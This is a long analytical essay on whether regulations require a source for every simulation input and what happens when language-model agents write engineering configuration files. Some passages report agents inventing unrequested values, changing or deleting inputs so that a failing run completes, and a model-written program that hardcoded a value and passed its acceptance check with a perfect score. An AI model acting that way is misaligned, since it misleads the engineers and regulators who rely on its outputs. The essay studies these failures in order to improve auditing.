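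Revision A has a separate factor, data pedigree, for the data used to develop the model. The k-epsilon turbulence model contains fixed constants, one of them 0.09, which researchers fitted to experiments decades ago. Their origin comes under data pedigree, while the inlet pressure that a user sets for one run comes under input pedigree. The distinction is useful for an OpenFOAM case because the user can leave the constants out of the files, and the program then uses its defaults.

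An auditor on a NASA project would ask for the scores and the evidence for each one. For input pedigree, the evidence is a list of inputs with their sources and uncertainties. Solver tolerance affects numerical error, which falls under the verification factor.

### Automated driving in the European Union

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the type-approval of fully automated vehicles, meaning the official approval a manufacturer needs before it can sell a vehicle type. Because manufacturers cannot test every traffic situation on a road, the regulation lets them use simulation for part of the evidence. A manufacturer that does so must show that its virtual toolchain, the simulation programs and models it used, is credible. United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving contain a very similar assessment.

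Part of the assessment concerns the pedigree of data and inputs. The manufacturer must document the data it used to validate its models, show that the data cover the functions being simulated, and describe how it calibrated the model parameters to the data. It must also consider how problems with data quality, such as sensor noise or bias, affect the uncertainty of the parameters. The auditor can therefore ask for the measurements behind a calibrated parameter and the procedure used to derive its value from them.

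The regulation does not treat all parameters alike. The manufacturer must use sensitivity analysis, which means changing parameters and watching the output, to find the most critical ones. Tire friction shows why this makes sense. A car braking at constant grip stops in a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 20 m/s, a friction coefficient of 0.8 gives 25.5 m, and 0.7 gives 29.1 m. A difference of 3.6 m can decide whether the simulated car hits a pedestrian, so the manufacturer needs good evidence for the friction value. The interval at which the program saves its output has no such effect.

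An approval authority would therefore expect thorough records for friction and much less for the output interval. This is more selective than tracing every parameter, but harder in one respect, because the manufacturer must first run additional simulations to find out which values matter enough to document thoroughly.

### Carbon storage: keeping all the inputs

In the United States, owners and operators of wells that inject carbon dioxide underground for permanent storage need a Class VI permit. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulation, 40 CFR 146.84, requires them to use a computer model to determine the area of review, the region where injection could endanger underground sources of drinking water. Some states run the permitting themselves under equivalent rules. Taverniers and colleagues mention regulatory assessments as one use of carbon storage simulations, and GEOS, the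 underground simulator in their work, can do calculations of the kind the EPA requires.

The operator must submit a plan that names the model, its assumptions and the site data it will be based on. The model must use detailed geological data about the layers that will hold and confine the gas, along with the expected injection pressures, rates and total volumes. It must also account for how data quality could affect its predictions. These rules come close to requiring a source for each value that describes the site. For example, an operator could hardly show that a value for permeability, a measure of how easily fluid moves through the rock, is based on site data without producing the core samples or well tests it came from.

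The operator must reevaluate the area at least every five years and keep all modeling inputs and data that support each reevaluation for ten years. The word "all" does appear in this part of the rule, so the requirement covers solver tolerances, which are modeling inputs. But a company could comply by archiving the GEOS input files and the data behind them, even if nobody could explain many of the numerical settings.

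The duty to state assumptions is harder to meet when an agent writes the input. In the system of Taverniers and colleagues, ordinary code fills some of the gaps in a request with default values and logs the component, field, value and reason for each. An operator could copy these entries into the plan. But the log omits the values that the language model wrote, so a plan that relied on it would list only some of the assumptions, with no sign that any were missing.

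### Flight software: a check on every value

A rule for flight software covers every value, but it applies to data loaded into an aircraft rather than to the inputs of an analysis. DO-178C, published by the standards body RTCA in 2011, is the usual way to show that airborne software meets certification requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one means of compliance, so an applicant could in principle propose another.

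In DO-178C, a parameter data item is a set of data that changes how software behaves without changing the program code, such as a configuration table that lists an aircraft's optional equipment for a flight computer. Developers may verify such a table separately from the code under certain conditions. They must then check that every element has the correct value, is consistent with the other elements and has the structure the requirements define. They must also show that the verification covered every element in the file.

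Such a table resembles a simulation's configuration file, but the two have different standards of correctness. An entry in a parameter data item is correct if it agrees with the software requirements, and an engineer can compare the two line by line. Most simulation inputs have no such document to be compared with. For example, the turbulence intensity at the nozzle inlet is a claim about a real gas flow, and the solver tolerance is a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

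A simulation result can end up in a product's software. Suppose engineers simulate the nozzle to find the highest safe inlet pressure, then put that limit into a table that an engine controller reads. A software auditor could trace the limit from the table back to a requirement and find everything in order. DO-178C would not extend that trace to the simulation behind the requirement, where the limit may depend on a turbulence intensity that a language model made up. Checking the simulation means examining the engineering analysis under whatever rules apply to it.

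### Whether AI authorship changes the duty

None of these rules distinguishes between inputs that a person chose and inputs that a language model wrote. Neither does the NRC's proposed section 50.221, which covers any simulation whose results support a safety assessment or a regulatory decision. An AI-written configuration file would therefore have to meet the same requirements as any other.

Responsibility does not pass to an AI agent either. Under Appendix B, a company may delegate quality assurance work to contractors, agents or consultants, but it "shall retain responsibility". Much of this sentence is decades old, and "agents" here means people and firms acting for the company. But if a company cannot transfer its responsibility to an outside engineering firm, it is unlikely to be able to transfer it to a program.

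NQA-1 is less clear on two questions. The first is whether an agent counts as a computer program "used for design analysis". If it does, the company must either accept it before use or independently verify the results of every analysis. It would be hard to show in advance that a language model chooses correctly within defined limits for each parameter, so in practice the company would have to verify the results. An agent that merely formats numbers from the request could reasonably be compared to a text editor, since it only prepares the input and OpenFOAM does the analysis. That comparison is much less convincing when the agent chooses the turbulence model.

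It is also unclear who counts as an independent verifier when an AI agent does the designing. The safer reading is that it should be someone other than the engineer who wrote the request. Although that engineer didn't write the files, they set the pressure ratio and perhaps the solver, and a supervisor who establishes the design inputs is normally barred from verifying the design. Review by a second language model may not meet the requirement either, since NQA-1 requires "competent individual(s) or group(s)".

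DO-178C gives the clearest rule for automated tools. Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool can be trusted for a given task. A tool that replaces or automates part of the process needs it only if nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard requires. A language model could therefore draft a parameter data item without qualification, provided engineers then checked every element as usual. The company may not skip this check on the grounds that the tool is generally reliable.

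The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied an existing regulation to AI-written documents, though in drug manufacturing rather than simulation. On April 2, 2026, it sent a warning letter, published as *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The firm had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA wrote that a firm using AI this way must review the documents to ensure that they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It treated the failure to do so as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which covers the duties of a firm's quality unit.

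The inspectors also found that the firm had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. The owner replied that she had not known this was required because the AI agent "never told" her. The FDA rejected this excuse and cited the exchange as evidence of overreliance on AI. If the firm resumes production, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for this work.

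The letter is limited evidence for simulation work. It doesn't bind the NRC or the EPA, and the firm had serious problems unrelated to AI, including insects and filth in the building and drugs released without microbiological tests. The FDA required a qualified person to check the firm's specifications, as NQA-1 requires for design analyses, but it didn't require the firm to trace each number in them to a source. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter does not mean the agency is against AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

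AI authorship makes the existing duties harder to meet. Under NQA-1, an engineer who picked 5% from experience can record that experience as the basis, and a reviewer can question it. If a language model picked the value, the reviewer has no basis to question. The analyst can still list the value as an assumption and mark it for verification, but somebody first has to notice that it is there.

| Rule | Whom it binds, and for what | What must be on record about inputs | Is a source for every value literally required? |
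|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50, Appendix B | US nuclear applicants and license holders; safety-related work | Evidence that people other than the designers verified the design | No; sources of analysis inputs do not appear |
| ASME NQA-1, Requirement 3 | Companies committed to it by license or contract; design analyses | Design inputs with sources; assumptions, marked if they need verification; inputs to computer calculations | No; only for design inputs |
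| Proposed 10 CFR 50.221 | Nuclear companies that opt in, if the NRC adopts it | Evaluation of uncertainty from inputs and assumptions; key assumptions | No; the effect of a value matters more than its origin |
| NASA-STD-7009 | NASA programs and contractors where invoked; simulations behind important decisions | A graded assessment of input pedigree, with evidence | No; only to reach levels 3 and 4 (Revision A) |
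| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Makers of fully automated vehicles that use simulation as evidence | Validation data, calibration procedures and the most critical parameters | No; the duty concentrates on data and critical parameters |
| 40 CFR 146.84 | Owners and operators of US carbon storage wells; the area of review | Model, assumptions and site data; all inputs to reevaluations, kept for ten years | No; "all" applies to keeping the inputs |
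| DO-178C | Developers of airborne software who use it to show compliance | Verification of every element in a parameter data item file | Every value needs a check against requirements, but these are not simulation inputs |

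## Whether every value needs a source

No major engineering rule requires a source for every simulation value, but recording one could still be a good idea. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The result of a simulation depends on its parameters.
2. A reviewer often cannot judge a value without knowing its origin.
3. Nobody can rely on a language model to explain later why it wrote a value.
4. Recording the origin is feasible.
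5. So each value should carry a trace link.

The four premises are at least partly true, but they don't fully support the conclusion that every value needs a link to a source. The second premise covers many values but not all, so a person could accept all four and still want links only for the values that matter. Requiring a link for each value takes an extra premise, either that nobody can tell in advance which values are safe to skip or that linking takes so little effort that sorting the values isn't worthwhile. Also, a value that the model made up has no source to link to.

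### Values with more and less influence

The first premise is true of a configuration file as a whole, but some parameters affect the result far more than others. Pipe flow is a good illustration because a formula gives the exact answer. When a liquid moves through a long, straight, round pipe without turbulence (laminar flow), the pressure drop is

Δp = 128 μ L Q / (π D⁴)

where μ is the viscosity, L the length of the pipe, Q the volume flowing per second and D the inner diameter. Suppose water at 20 °C, with a viscosity of 0.001 Pa·s, flows at 10 milliliters per second through 10 meters of pipe with a diameter of 10 mm.

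| Change to the input | Pressure drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 407.4 Pa | |
| Diameter 1% larger | 391.5 Pa | −3.9% |
| Viscosity 1% higher | 411.5 Pa | +1% |
| Density 1% higher | 407.4 Pa | None |
| Solver tolerance ten times tighter | About 407.4 Pa | Negligible, if the solver was already close to the answer |

The diameter has the most influence because the formula raises it to the fourth power. Tracing the tolerance while taking the diameter on trust is a poor use of an engineer's time. So the first premise seems to support linking the diameter, and perhaps the viscosity, to a source, but not everything else in the file.

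One problem with this objection is that a value's effect on the result also depends on how wrong the value might be, and the engineer usually needs the source to know that. A 1% error in viscosity changes the pressure drop only a quarter as much as a 1% error in diameter. But a careful measurement might fix the diameter to within 0.5%, which changes the pressure drop by about 2%, while the viscosity of water falls by about 11% between 20 and 25 °C, which changes the pressure drop by about 11%. If somebody copied the viscosity from a table without recording the temperature, it is the larger source of uncertainty.

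A value's influence can also change abruptly. Density doesn't appear in the formula, but it helps determine whether the flow is laminar. The Reynolds number, the usual measure of this, is about 1,270 here, and turbulence in pipes typically starts above 2,300. A liquid twice as dense with the same viscosity would reach about 2,550, and the formula might no longer apply. Similarly, a solver tolerance is harmless unless it is so loose that the program stops far from the answer.

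A ranking of inputs from one simulation also does not carry over to the next. *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) describes a simulation of a heart with an implanted pump. The simulation team tested how strongly the predicted flows responded to blood density, viscosity, heart rate, pressure in the atrium, the fraction of blood that the heart ejects per beat, and the coefficients that describe flow through the aorta and the pump. The flows responded most strongly to heart rate, ejected fraction and the pump coefficients, and less strongly to viscosity, which matters so much in the pipe.

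### What a reviewer can tell from the number alone

A good reviewer doesn't always need a source. Anyone who has worked with gases will accept a heat-capacity ratio of 1.4 for air, and a regulator can rerun a calculation with its own inputs. Reviewing without sources works well for familiar constants but less well for numbers specific to one machine. The steam generators at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California are an expensive example of the problem.

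A steam generator passes hot water from the reactor through thousands of tubes to boil a separate supply of water around them. In January 2012, a tube in one of San Onofre's new steam generators began to leak after 11 months of operation. The flow had made tubes vibrate and wear against each other. Eight tubes failed later pressure tests, and in June 2013 the operator, Southern California Edison, announced that it would permanently close the plant's two remaining reactors.

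Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had designed the steam generators with two programs. The first, FIT-III, calculated the flow, including its speed in the gaps between the tubes. The second, FIVATS, took that speed as an input and calculated whether the tubes would become unstable. The speed in a gap is

V_gap = V × P / (P − D)

where V is the speed the flow would have if the tubes weren't there, P is the distance between tube centers and D is the tube diameter, 0.75 inches. The ASME method that Mitsubishi had adopted uses the narrow gap, with P = 1.0 inch, which gives 4 V. FIT-III used the wide gap, with P = 1.73 inches, which gives only 1.77 V. By this formula, the vibration program received less than half the speed it needed.

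NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013) traces the mistake to a handover between two groups at Mitsubishi. The research center that ran FIT-III knew the speeds were for the wide gap, but the design section, which received them in a spreadsheet, thought they were for the narrow one. The FIT-III manual did not define which speed the program produced, and the design section had not clearly asked for the narrow-gap speed when it ordered the analysis.

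According to the NRC's inspection report *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), FIT-III underestimated flow speeds in the curved part of the tubes by a factor of 2.5 to 3. It also overestimated the density of the steam and water mixture. Together, these errors made the tubes look 20 to 40% further from instability than they were. With better values, some tubes would have failed Mitsubishi's design criterion.

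Edison's staff questioned the FIT-III results in design reviews, and Mitsubishi responded to concerns about the speeds by comparing them with those for its other steam generators of the same type. FIT-III had also produced those speeds, so they contained the same error, and the agreement was no evidence that either set was right. This is the best support in the case for the second premise, because the speeds looked normal beside the others and a reviewer had to know their source to see why the comparison was worthless.

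Still, San Onofre supports recording what a value means as well as where it came from. The design section already knew that the speeds came from FIT-III, so a label with just the program's name would not have helped. The section lacked a definition of the quantity and a note that somebody had to convert it. The wrong speeds were also not the only cause. NRC (2012) concluded that manufacturing issues had contributed, and later inspections found that the bars meant to hold the tubes steady had not done so. Five plants had steam generators designed with the wrong speeds, but only San Onofre's became unstable in this way. Mitsubishi had adapted FIT-III to this type of steam generator in 1992, so the error persisted for about twenty years.

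The December 2013 notice of violation, also titled *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), cites Edison for failing to check the first program's output and the second's input against the ASME method. That is a failure of design verification under Appendix B, so the legal finding was not about missing sources either.

### Asking the model afterwards

Suppose an auditor asks the agent why it set the turbulence intensity at the nozzle inlet to 5%. Its answer might be that 5% is a common estimate for flow in ducts. That could be a good reason, but the model generated it in response to the question, and nothing links it to how the model chose the value when it wrote the file. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the sentences that models cited as the basis for an answer often did not reproduce that answer.

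Newer models may do better, and an agent with a complete log of its work can probably look up what it retrieved and when. But the auditor is then relying on a log that had to be saved while the agent was working, which is the practice being argued for. A later explanation is more useful as a proposed justification that an engineer can check.

### Whether recording the origin is feasible

Recording a source is easy for many values. The agent's own code can record which tutorial it copied, which rule it ran and which default it filled in. The GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues already does this for defaults. Values that the language model writes are harder to trace because the surrounding code receives only the finished text. These are the values an auditor most wants to know about, so a skeptic could fairly object that recording sources is easy only where it matters least.

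If a value appears nowhere in the request, the retrieved examples or the output of any rule, the code can label it "written by the model, no source found", so the auditor knows where to start. Finding a match is weaker evidence of a value's origin than finding none, because a common number such as 0.01 may appear in a retrieved file by coincidence.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

Engineers who simulate medical devices use a graded alternative, in which the amount of evidence depends on what could go wrong. It comes from V&V 40, a standard that ASME published in 2018. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain its main terms:

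- The question of interest is the decision or concern that the engineers want to resolve.
- The context of use is the exact role of the simulation in answering that question, including what other evidence they will use.
- Model influence is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the harm could be if the answer is wrong.

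Model influence and decision consequence together determine model risk. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence must be that the simulation is credible. The model's inputs are a separate factor to assess in the list that *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* reproduces from the standard.

The FDA recommends much the same approach to companies that submit simulations of medical devices. Its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), applies to models based on physics or other known mechanisms, so it would cover a CFD case but not a stand-alone machine learning model. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, summarized it in a presentation with the same title. The question of interest should be about the real world and fairly narrow, so "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For each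 kind of evidence, the company defines a scale of effort and picks a level that suits the risk. In a bench test, for example, it could test one sample, several, or enough for a statistically meaningful result. The company explains beforehand why the planned evidence should be enough, and afterward whether it was. The guidance does not set a required level of credibility.

#### A blood pump, worked through

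Goodin and Taskin describe applying V&V 40 to a small centrifugal pump that supports a failing heart. The question of interest is whether the pump's flow keeps hemolysis, the destruction of the patient's red blood cells, acceptably low. The pump runs at 2 to 6 liters per minute and 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions per minute. In the context of use, engineers measure hemolysis in the laboratory at three operating conditions and rely on simulation alone at two extreme ones.

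Model influence is high because the model is the only evidence at the two extreme conditions. Decision consequence is also high because a patient with a bad pump may need surgery to replace it. This combination scores 5 out of 5 on the standard's risk map, as Goodin and Taskin show it. The heart simulation with the implanted pump scored 3 because its influence was low, since animal tests and clinical trials were due to follow it.

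Because a score of 5 calls for thorough work, the engineers estimated the numerical error, repeated each laboratory measurement five times, and calculated how uncertainty in the fluid properties, flow rate and pump speed affected the predictions. The hemolysis figures are hypothetical. Hemolysis was acceptable at the first measured condition, but given the uncertainty, it might have exceeded the limit at the other two measured conditions. Of the predictions for the two conditions without measurements, the study accepted one and judged the other not credible enough. The engineers would need more evidence, perhaps from animal tests, before they could call the pump acceptable over its full range.

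The risk score applies to the simulation as a whole, but the same thinking can rank the inputs within it. A common formula for hemolysis is

HI = A × τ^β × t^α

where τ is the shear stress on the blood, t is how long the stress lasts, and A, β and α are constants that researchers fitted to experiments. Published values differ. The exponents have a lot of leverage: at a stress of 300 Pa, raising β from 2.00 to 2.02 increases the predicted hemolysis by 12%. The three constants also belong together, because researchers fit them to the same data. An agent that took A from one paper and β from another would produce a formula that fits neither experiment, and each number would look normal by itself. For this pump, the constants deserve a full justification, including which blood and which range of stresses the experiments used.

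Grading requires someone to decide what is important before doing the work that would show it, and grading an item by its label rather than its effect can leave out something important. Mitsubishi made this mistake at San Onofre when it did not class FIT-III and FIVATS as safety-related software, because the vibration method came from an appendix to the ASME code that was labeled non-mandatory. The NRC noted in its inspection of the company that the programs therefore missed a quality review they should have received.

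### Three objections to the whole exercise

Validating a simulation's output against measurements does not replace tracing its inputs, though some engineers would say it is enough. Measurements are often missing for the conditions the simulation is supposed to predict, as with the pump's two extreme operating points. A simulation can also match every available measurement and still contain a fault.

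*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that a language model wrote to simulate loan applications. In the historical records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. The program read each applicant's time from the records but ignored it and used a fixed value of one day. It reproduced all the recorded outcomes and passed its acceptance check with a perfect score. When the researchers asked what would happen if one applicant finished in a second, the program's answer was a full day late.

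Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to such what-if questions. When programs had to reproduce the records exactly, 207 wrong answers remained. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues then added small tests that changed an input and checked whether the output responded as it should. This left 5 wrong answers but also rejected some correct ones. Almost all of the improvement came from one of the three platforms they studied, and none of the programs simulated fluids. The remedy was more testing rather than better records. An origin label on the duration ("fixed value from the process document" instead of "applicant's record") would have revealed the same fault only to someone who read it and saw why it mattered.

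A second complaint is that human engineers routinely leave defaults unexplained, so it is unfair to demand more of an agent. Engineers do this, and San Onofre shows that people can lose track of what a number means without AI being involved. The complaint is a good argument against a double standard, since if a company accepts an engineer's file with a default tolerance and no comment, the same tolerance in an agent's file is no worse. But it is still reasonable to expect more from the agent, because an engineer who left a default can often say so, which an agent cannot reliably do, and because software can label values as it works with much less effort than a busy engineer.

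The hardest objection is that complete paperwork can give false assurance. A file with a source beside every number looks reliable, so a reviewer may check it less carefully. San Onofre is again an example. Two Mitsubishi reports stated that the flow model used a spacing of 1.0 inch in one direction and 1.73 inches in the other. According to the NRC, Edison approved both reports in 2008, one in January and the other in April. The information that could have exposed the error was in approved documents four years before the leak, but nobody connected it to the input of the vibration program.

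Trace links do not help if nobody follows them, and some will be false. A company can reduce this risk by marking values that have no source, so that nobody is tempted to invent one to fill the column, and by keeping the number of full justifications small enough for a person to read them properly. Neither practice eliminates the risk, and a company that treats a full column of sources as proof of a good simulation may be worse off than one with no such column.

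### A label for every value, a justification for a few

The argument for sourcing every value is much stronger if it separates two records, an origin label and a full justification. An origin label briefly states the kind of source and where to find it, such as "tutorial, OpenFOAM v2312" with the file path, or "written by the model, no source found". Where a source exists, the label is a brief trace link. A full justification covers the source, whether it applies to this case, how uncertain the value is, and how the result changes when the value does.

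Sourcing every value takes far more work than sourcing only the influential ones. The figures below are illustrative and assume a case with 200 values, of which 10 turn out to be influential.

| | Origin label | Full justification |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The agent's code, as it writes the file | An engineer |
| Time per value | Close to none, once the code exists | About 4 hours |
| All 200 values | 1 hour to spot-check 20 labels | 800 hours, or 20 working weeks |
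| The 10 influential values | Already included | 40 hours, or 1 working week |

Most companies cannot spend twenty weeks of work on one simulation, and much of that time would go into settings that hardly affect the result. One week may be acceptable for a safety case but too much for an early design study. The labels take little enough effort to keep for every value. If a value ranked as unimportant turns out to matter, the engineer can still find out where it came from.

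Finding the influential values by changing all 200 one at a time takes 200 extra runs. Engineers can avoid most of these runs by testing settings in groups, for example by tightening every solver tolerance at once. If the result barely changes, they don't need to test each setting in that group separately.

Which values belong in the small group depends on what the engineer wants to know. Because the air in the nozzle reaches the speed of sound at the throat, the mass that passes through each second is proportional to the total pressure at the inlet. If the engineer wants to know that mass, a 1% error in the pressure makes the answer wrong by 1%. The turbulence intensity of 5% has very little effect on the mass, so a label reading "written by the model, no source found" would be good enough. If the engineer instead wants to know where the flow separates from the wall beyond the throat, turbulence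 could matter a great deal, and the same 5% would need a justification or a measurement.

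## How the origin of a value is lost when a language model writes the file

An agent can label a value with its origin only while it still has that information, and most agents lose it between the request and the finished file. This can happen when the model fills gaps in the request without comment, when it returns files that list values without their origins, when the simulation program adds its own defaults, or when the repair loop overwrites values whose origin was known. A successful run does little to reveal these losses, because a simulation can finish, and even conserve mass, with inputs the user never requested.

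### Choices that the request leaves open

One of the example requests that Yue and colleagues published with Foam-Agent asks for a Bénard cell, a layer of fluid that circulates because it is warmer below than above. The request gives the domain size, run time, time step, save interval, and wall temperatures of 301 K and 300 K. It does not name the fluid, so the agent has to supply the viscosity and thermal expansion. It also does not specify which wall is warmer, and the fluid would stay still if it were the upper one. An engineer would infer the lower wall from the name of the case, and a model probably would too. The finished file shows a temperature at each wall, but not that the user gave both temperatures and the model assigned them to the walls.

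Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, studied such gaps with JutulGPT, an agent that writes and runs simulations of underground reservoirs. In one test, they asked for two simulations of water pushing oil across a square reservoir, one with "favorable" and one with "unfavorable" displacement. They specified the general set-up and the amount of water to inject, and invited the agent to ask questions if anything was missing. The published account of the run includes no questions from the agent. Its first script sets 13 grid, rock, fluid and pressure values that were not in the request, such as a side length of 1,000 m, a porosity of 0.3 and an initial pressure of 150 bar.

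The agent's notes from this run do not reliably explain its choices. Displacement is favorable when the injected water moves less easily than the oil, because the water then pushes the oil ahead of it instead of breaking through. While planning, the agent wrote that favorable displacement means less viscous water pushing more viscous oil, which is backwards. Yet its script made the water five times as viscous as the oil by default, which is the favorable case, and its later explanation stated the relation correctly. An auditor who relied on the planning notes to explain the viscosities would find a reason that contradicts the values.

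A larger test went better. The request described a three-layer reservoir and included instructions to consult the user on important decisions and state all assumptions. The agent asked about porosity, viscosities, densities, initial conditions and several other choices, and proposed a value with a short reason for each. The user rejected the constant porosity it suggested and had it vary porosity within each layer. All these values now had a good origin because a named person had decided them. But an agent can ask only about choices it recognizes, and this one missed a choice that changed the result.

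### Files that contain only values

Foam-Agent's instructions to the model that writes each file end with "Provide only the code—no explanations, comments, or additional text." If the model is writing the nozzle's 0/k file, its input contains the request, a similar tutorial, the files written so far and an instruction to apply its own expertise to the numbers. Any of these could lead to a turbulence energy of 37.5 m²/s², but the reply gives the number without its source. The same prompt states that the similar case "is always correct" and recommends it as a template if it fits the request closely, so a tutorial's setting can be copied into the new file without being marked as borrowed.

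The agent's code saves the reply as a configuration file, and OpenFOAM could not read the file if it contained a paragraph of explanation. This is a practical reason to ban explanations, but the ban on comments is harder to justify this way, because OpenFOAM ignores properly marked comments.

Foam-Agent logs every call to the model with its inputs and outputs. If the company kept the log, an auditor could find the call that produced 0/k and search its prompt for 37.5. This could work for a handful of values, but it would be very slow for a whole case, because the log only links files to prompts and the auditor would have to search for each value's source separately.

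The GEOS system of Taverniers and colleagues goes further by keeping an assumption log, but the log covers only the defaults that ordinary code fills in. It omits the values that the language model wrote because the model returns XML with those fields already filled, so the code adds no default and logs nothing. The XML also does not show whether the model took a value from the request or inferred it.

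Suppose a request omits the porosity of one rock layer and the code has a default for it. If the model leaves the field empty, the default appears in the log as an assumption, but if the model makes up a porosity, the log has no entry for it. The more gaps the model fills this way, the shorter and more reassuring the list of assumptions becomes.

### Defaults that nobody chose

In the three-layer test, JutulGPT missed the choice of compressibility, which determines how much a fluid's density rises with pressure. The agent's script used a standard simulator component without setting this property, and the component's default was compressible. The agent did not identify this as a choice, so it neither asked the user nor logged an assumption. The script also contained no line about compressibility for a reviewer to notice.

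Lie and colleagues had an agent describe a finished simulation model in three texts of decreasing detail. They gave each text to a new agent, which saw nothing else and rebuilt the model from it. All three rebuilt models ran and gave plausible results, but none matched the original.

| Text given to the new agent | Main differences from the original model |
|---|---|
| Instructions for exact reproduction | Different random values for the rock in each cell |
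| Technical report with equations | Incompressible fluids; different random rock values |
| Short description in the style of a journal | Incompressible fluids; some wells in other places; a different dome shape, and so a different volume of pores |

The technical report did not mention how density depends on pressure, so the new agent set the compressibility to zero, which changed the flow a great deal. In the original model, compression of the oil reduced the difference in density between oil and water, and the two stayed fairly mixed. In the rebuilt model, the heavier water sank and ran along the bottom layer. The short description was worse than the report's omission because it wrongly gave the fluids "constant densities". A reader tracing the rebuilt model's densities would therefore find a document that supports them, even though it misdescribes the original model.

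The exact instructions failed for a different reason. They included the random number seed, 12345, and the new agent used it. But the original script drew its random numbers layer by layer, while the new one drew them cell by cell, so the same seed gave each cell a different permeability than in the original. The seed was fully traceable but did not determine the result on its own. The effect on the flow was probably small because the permeabilities of neighboring cells were unrelated, and the differences tended to average out.

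Human modelers leave the same kinds of gaps. In a carbon storage benchmark cited by Lie and colleagues, 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed problem description, yet the choices they did not report affected the results at least as much as the computational choices they documented. An agent could in principle do better because it can save everything it does, but that record would not explain a value the agent wrote without making a decision about it.

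### Repairs that change values

When a run crashes, the agent edits the files and tries again, and each edit can break a correct link between a value and its source. Suppose a record traces the nozzle's solver tolerance of 0.01 to the k-epsilon tutorials. If a repair changes the tolerance to 0.1 and nobody updates the record, the file now has a false trace link, which is more misleading than having no link.

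Foam-Agent's one safeguard against this is an instruction not to fix an error by changing a parameter that the user declared in the request. This protects the nozzle's pressure ratio of 2.3, but not the turbulence intensity, the tolerance or the scheme for epsilon. The instructions also forbid the model to ask the user questions, so it has to settle any doubt by itself. To correct one entry, the model rewrites the whole file, so any other entry can change too.

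While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues had the model regenerate a whole input file to remove some warnings about events, the entries that schedule what the simulator does and when. The new file no longer produced the warnings, but it had also lost the event that drove the solver, and GEOS exited without computing a single time step. In a later test of a model that reviewed input files, one correction fixed the intended mistake but also changed an unrelated setting, how often the program writes statistics.

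Deleting the faulty part of a file is a common way to clear an error message. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair in which the faulty block, the term for change over time, referred to a material property that the file had not defined. Deleting the block removes the error but turns a simulation of how something changes into one of its final, steady state.

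#### A deleted viscosity

A repair can also replace a missing value with a new one. In *IteraSim RAG*, Kumar (2026) tested an OpenFOAM agent on a lid-driven cavity, a box of fluid whose sliding lid drags the fluid around. Kumar deleted the line with the kinematic viscosity, ν, which made OpenFOAM stop. The agent received only a notice that the run had ended with a fatal error and an instruction to correct the fault so that the case ran to the end. It located the error, inserted a viscosity of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s and ran the case to its end time of 0.5 s. Kumar reports this as a successful repair that recovered the standard cavity solution.

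Whether it did depends on the value Kumar deleted, which the test description does not include. An appendix to the paper gives the standard OpenFOAM tutorial values for this cavity: a side of 0.1 m, a lid speed of 1 m/s and a viscosity of 0.01 m²/s. The appendix describes a different run, in which the agent built the cavity from a prompt. But the repair test used the same solver and end time, so the original viscosity was most likely 0.01 m²/s.

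The cavity's Reynolds number shows how much is at stake:

Re = U L / ν

where U is the speed of the lid and L the side of the box.

| Viscosity | Reynolds number |
|---|---|
| 0.01 m²/s (tutorial) | 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s (after the repair) | 1 × 0.1 / 0.000015 ≈ 6,700 |

At a Reynolds number of 10, friction quickly spreads the lid's motion through the box, and the flow soon settles. At 6,700, the flow would still be developing after 0.5 s, when the lid has traveled only five box widths. If the original viscosity was 0.01, the agent's repair changed the problem being solved, and the result could not be the standard solution. If the original viscosity was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the repair was correct. The case runs to the end with either viscosity, so the successful run does not show which one was original.

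The origin of the new number is also uncertain. It is close to the viscosity of air at room temperature, and two of Foam-Agent's example requests, both for flow around wings, use exactly this value. Kumar notes that the agent did not need to retrieve any documents to diagnose the error. The number therefore probably came from the model's training or from a set of fixed reference notes in its prompt. The notes are proprietary, so an outside auditor could not easily tell which.

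Taverniers and colleagues got a better result in a similar test. They removed a table of flow properties from a GEOS file, and the model restored it with the right values and changed nothing else. The request contained the values, so the model could read them during the repair. The report that Kumar's agent received did not include the viscosity, so the agent would have had to check the tutorial or ask to repair the file reliably.

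### Eighty attempts at two carbon storage problems

The main experiment by Taverniers and colleagues suggests that the values a model writes are wrong often enough for their missing origins to matter beyond paperwork, at least for values that the model has to work out. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write GEOS files for two problems. One follows a plume of carbon dioxide that is already underground at the start, and the other has one well that injects carbon dioxide and another that extracts fluid.

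The model attempted each problem 10 times in each of four configurations, for 80 attempts in all. The first configuration used the model alone. The second added documentation, example files and fixed instructions for building the input. The third added code that corrects structural mistakes, such as a missing declaration or a reference to the wrong mesh region. The fourth added code that calculates certain values by rule and writes them into the file.

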